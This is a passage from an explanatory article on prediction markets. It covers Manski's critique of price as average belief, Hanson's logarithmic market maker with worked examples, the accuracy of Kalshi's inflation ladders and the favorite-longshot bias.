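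A taker only chooses a side, so each trade reveals just which side of the price the taker's belief is on.

Some of the opponents might know the outcome, like the man from the depot. The contract terms on Robinhood's page bar employees of the agency that publishes the figure, and anyone else with important nonpublic information, from trading. If makers doubted that these rules worked, they would have to set their prices further apart.

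### Whose belief is the price?

In 2006, the economist Charles Manski showed that a price may be far from the traders' average belief. He assumed that all traders have the same budget, say $100, and that each bets all of it on whichever side looks profitable. Let *π* be the price and *S* the share of traders who think the event more likely than *π*. Each of them buys 100/*π* contracts. Each of the others takes the opposite side, which costs 1 − *π*, and gets 100/(1 − *π*) contracts. The two sides must hold equal numbers, so

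*S*/*π* = (1 − *S*)/(1 − *π*), which gives *S* = *π*.

On this account, a price of $0.20 for "above 3.4%" means that 20% of traders thought the chance was more than 20%. We don't know how much more, so the average belief could be anywhere from about 4% to about 36%. It is lowest if those traders thought the chance was just over 20% and everyone else thought it was zero (0.2 × 20% = 4%). It is highest if those traders were certain and everyone else thought the chance was just under 20% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36%).

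Ann, Bob and Cora put the chance of a customs delay at 20%, 40% and 60%. If they trade under Manski's assumptions, the price is $0.40, which happens to be the average of their beliefs. Cora spends her $100 on 250 contracts, and Ann takes the other side of 167. Bob, who is indifferent at that price, takes the other side of the remaining 83. If Cora raised her estimate to 90%, she would still have only $100 to spend, so the price would stay at $0.40 even though the average belief would rise to 50%.

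The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that few people bet everything they have on a small advantage. Suppose instead that traders value money by its logarithm, so that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* then buys

*y*(*q* − *π*)/(*π*(1 − *π*))

contracts, or sells them if the number is negative. Purchases and sales cancel only when *π* is the average belief, weighted by wealth. With $100 each and Cora at 90%, the price is $0.50. Cora buys 160 contracts, and Ann and Bob sell 120 and 40. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the price usually stays close to the average under other plausible attitudes to risk.

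In their reply, the price is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Cora had $300 and the others still had $100 each, the price would be (3 × 90 + 20 + 40)/5 = 66 cents. This weighting is an advantage only if the richer traders got rich by being right.

Manski's doubt also matters less when the goal is to estimate the mean from a ladder. Even if his assumptions held at every threshold of the Interactive Brokers ladder, the average of the traders' own means would lie between 3.33% and 3.43%, a range about as precise as the published figure. Under the same assumptions, a price of $0.50 on a single contract would be compatible with an average belief anywhere from 25% to 75%.

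Fees can move a contract's price away from the true probability. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the two are equal and then adds fees. An equal charge on both sides of a trade leaves the price unchanged, but a charge on winnings generally moves it.

### A market maker that always quotes a price

A market on Ann's parcel would have few traders, so a trader would usually find nobody to trade with. In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker for such markets. A sponsor puts up money, and a formula based on the logarithmic score sets a price at which anyone can buy or sell.

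1. The market opens at some probability, for example 50%.
2. A trader may change the current probability to any other number.
3. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the logarithm of the new probability given to that outcome divided by the old one. If this is negative, the trader pays.

Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that the parcel will take 4 days or less. If she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8, she gains ln(0.8/0.5) = ln 1.6 = 0.47 if she is right. Otherwise the relevant probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, and she loses ln 2.5 = 0.92. Here are her results at $100 a unit:

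| Ann moves the price to | If 4 days or less | If 10 days | She expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | $16.70 |
| 0.80 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | $19.27 |
| 0.90 | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | $14.83 |

She does best by moving the price to her own belief. She doesn't need to know about logarithms to do this, because on the screen she just buys tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, and their price rises as she buys. Every 100 tickets multiply the odds by *e*, about 2.72. Going from even odds to 4 to 1 takes 100 × ln 4 ≈ 139 tickets, which cost her $91.63, or an average of 66 cents each.

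Bob gives the same event 60%, so he moves the price from 0.8 to 0.6. He gains $69.31 if customs stops the parcel and loses $28.77 if it doesn't. He would have won or lost the same amounts by swapping logarithmic penalties with Ann, but in the market he doesn't have to deal with her directly.

The sponsor's profit or loss depends only on the first and last prices, because the steps in between cancel. If the parcel comes within 4 days, the sponsor pays Ann $47.00 and collects $28.77 from Bob, for a net cost of 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $18.23. If it takes 10 days, the sponsor makes $22.31. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the correct answer to 1. In a market with two outcomes that opens at 0.5, that loss is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 = 0.69 a unit, or $69.31 here, however many people trade.

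A larger unit lets people trade more before the price moves much, but the possible loss grows in proportion. As with the Even Odds rule, the incentive to be honest also depends on Ann trading only once. If she can trade again, she might gain by first misleading Bob and then trading against him.

The formula also works for a number if we split the number line into intervals and give each a probability. If Ann's four delivery times open at 25% each, the sponsor can lose at most ln 4 = 1.39 a unit. A trader who wants to bet on "3 or 4 days" buys equal numbers of tickets on both. Raising the pair's total probability from 50% to 80% raises each of the two from 25% to 40% and lowers each of the others to 10%. As before, the trader gains ln 1.6 if the bet is right and loses ln 2.5 if it is wrong.

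All prices come from one list of probabilities, so they can't get out of order. They could if each threshold had its own two-outcome market. The sponsor could also lose more that way, up to 4 × ln 2 = 2.77 per unit for the four inflation thresholds, compared with ln 5 = 1.61 for one market with five outcomes.

The sponsor's largest possible loss grows slowly as the intervals get finer, by ln 2 per unit each time their number doubles. With 1,000 equal intervals it is 6.9 per unit, and it has no limit if traders can bet on ever smaller intervals. A sponsor who wants a continuous market can use the continuous ranked probability score instead. If the opening forecast is 50% at every threshold from 2 to 10 days, its penalty is 0.25 × 8 = 2 whatever happens, so the sponsor can't lose more than 2 per unit.

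Kalshi's economic contracts don't depend on such a formula. They trade through an ordinary order book, where people and firms post the prices.

### How accurate the ladders have been

Torres also published prices before the two previous inflation figures were released, in *Only 27% Chance of a Hotter-Than Expected CPI Tomorrow* (2026) and *US CPI 3.3% “Yes” Undervalued at $0.53* (2026).

| Figure for | Mean from the ladder | Economists' median forecast | Official figure |
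|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3.80% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| July | 3.36% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| August | 3.38% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

In June, the prices implied only a 4% chance of 3.6% or less. The economists did no better, since the lowest of their 51 forecasts was 3.6%.

In August and September, the trader Torres called five contracts on US inflation undervalued. At the listed prices, one of each would have cost $1.56, and three of the five paid $1 each. If the prices were right and the five outcomes independent, three or more would pay about one time in six, so this result isn't much evidence against the market.

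Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's ladders with Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters over a longer record, using figures published since 2022. The table gives the average absolute error on the day of release, in percentage points.

| | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
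| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Only the advantage on overall inflation is more than noise, and it is slight. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time. For the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the Kalshi median was right on the day before every meeting, while futures missed by an average of 0.01 percentage points. That difference comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi traders correctly favored a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut.

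So a ladder predicts one number about as well as a panel of professionals, with the advantage that it updates continuously and gives a whole distribution. Angelini studied Kalshi's ladders for monthly inflation, from 30 days to an hour before each release. When the previous figure was 0.1 points above the Reuters consensus, the implied chance that the next figure would exceed 0.3% was about 4.7 percentage points higher, even though the ladder's mean did not systematically move away from the economists' forecast. These probabilities helped predict which months would have high inflation, including months when the mean was close to the consensus.

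A distribution should also have the right width and position, so that outcomes fall in its bottom tenth a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other share. Diercks and colleagues tested this and found no clear fault for interest rates or for inflation without food and energy. For overall inflation and unemployment, low figures came up slightly more often than the distributions implied. One explanation is that traders pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, as Ann would for a customs ticket if a delay hurt her business. In that case, prices overstate the chance of high inflation even if no trader overestimates it.

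### Long shots

Market prices are least reliable for contracts that rarely pay. Bürgi and colleagues examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts on many subjects. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the markets approached closing. But contracts costing less than 10 cents won far less often than their buyers needed to break even, and the average loss on them was very large. Expensive contracts in some price ranges won more often than needed and made a small profit. Gamblers call this overpricing of long shots the **favorite–longshot bias**.

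Some of it follows from the rules of the exchange. A contract can't cost less than a cent, so a contract on an outcome with one chance in a thousand costs at least ten times what it is worth. In Whelan's model, fees have a similar effect. Suppose every contract carries a one-cent fee and prices match the true chances. A buyer at 5 cents pays 6 and loses 17% of that on average, while a buyer at 95 cents pays 96 and loses 1%.

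The bias mostly affects a ladder's spread. Suppose the two end groups of the August ladder, at 10% and 7%, were half as likely as their prices implied. The mean would stay at 3.38%, but the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, would fall from 0.10 to 0.09 points. Anyone using the ladder to judge the risk of extreme inflation would overestimate it by a factor of two. The Kalshi study doesn't show whether economic ladders have a bias this large, because most of its contracts are about other things.

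Kalshi plans to launch CPI futures with a straight-line payoff in December 2026, according to *从押注大选到交易通胀* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Its yes-no contracts, which pay in steps, attract mostly individuals, whereas banks and funds want gains and losses that grow with the size of the figure. The Chicago exchange CME tried the same product in 2004 and dropped it in 2006. Michael Ashton, a trader who helped make that market and now works on Kalshi's version, blamed the CME product's failure partly on a shortage of firms willing to quote prices.
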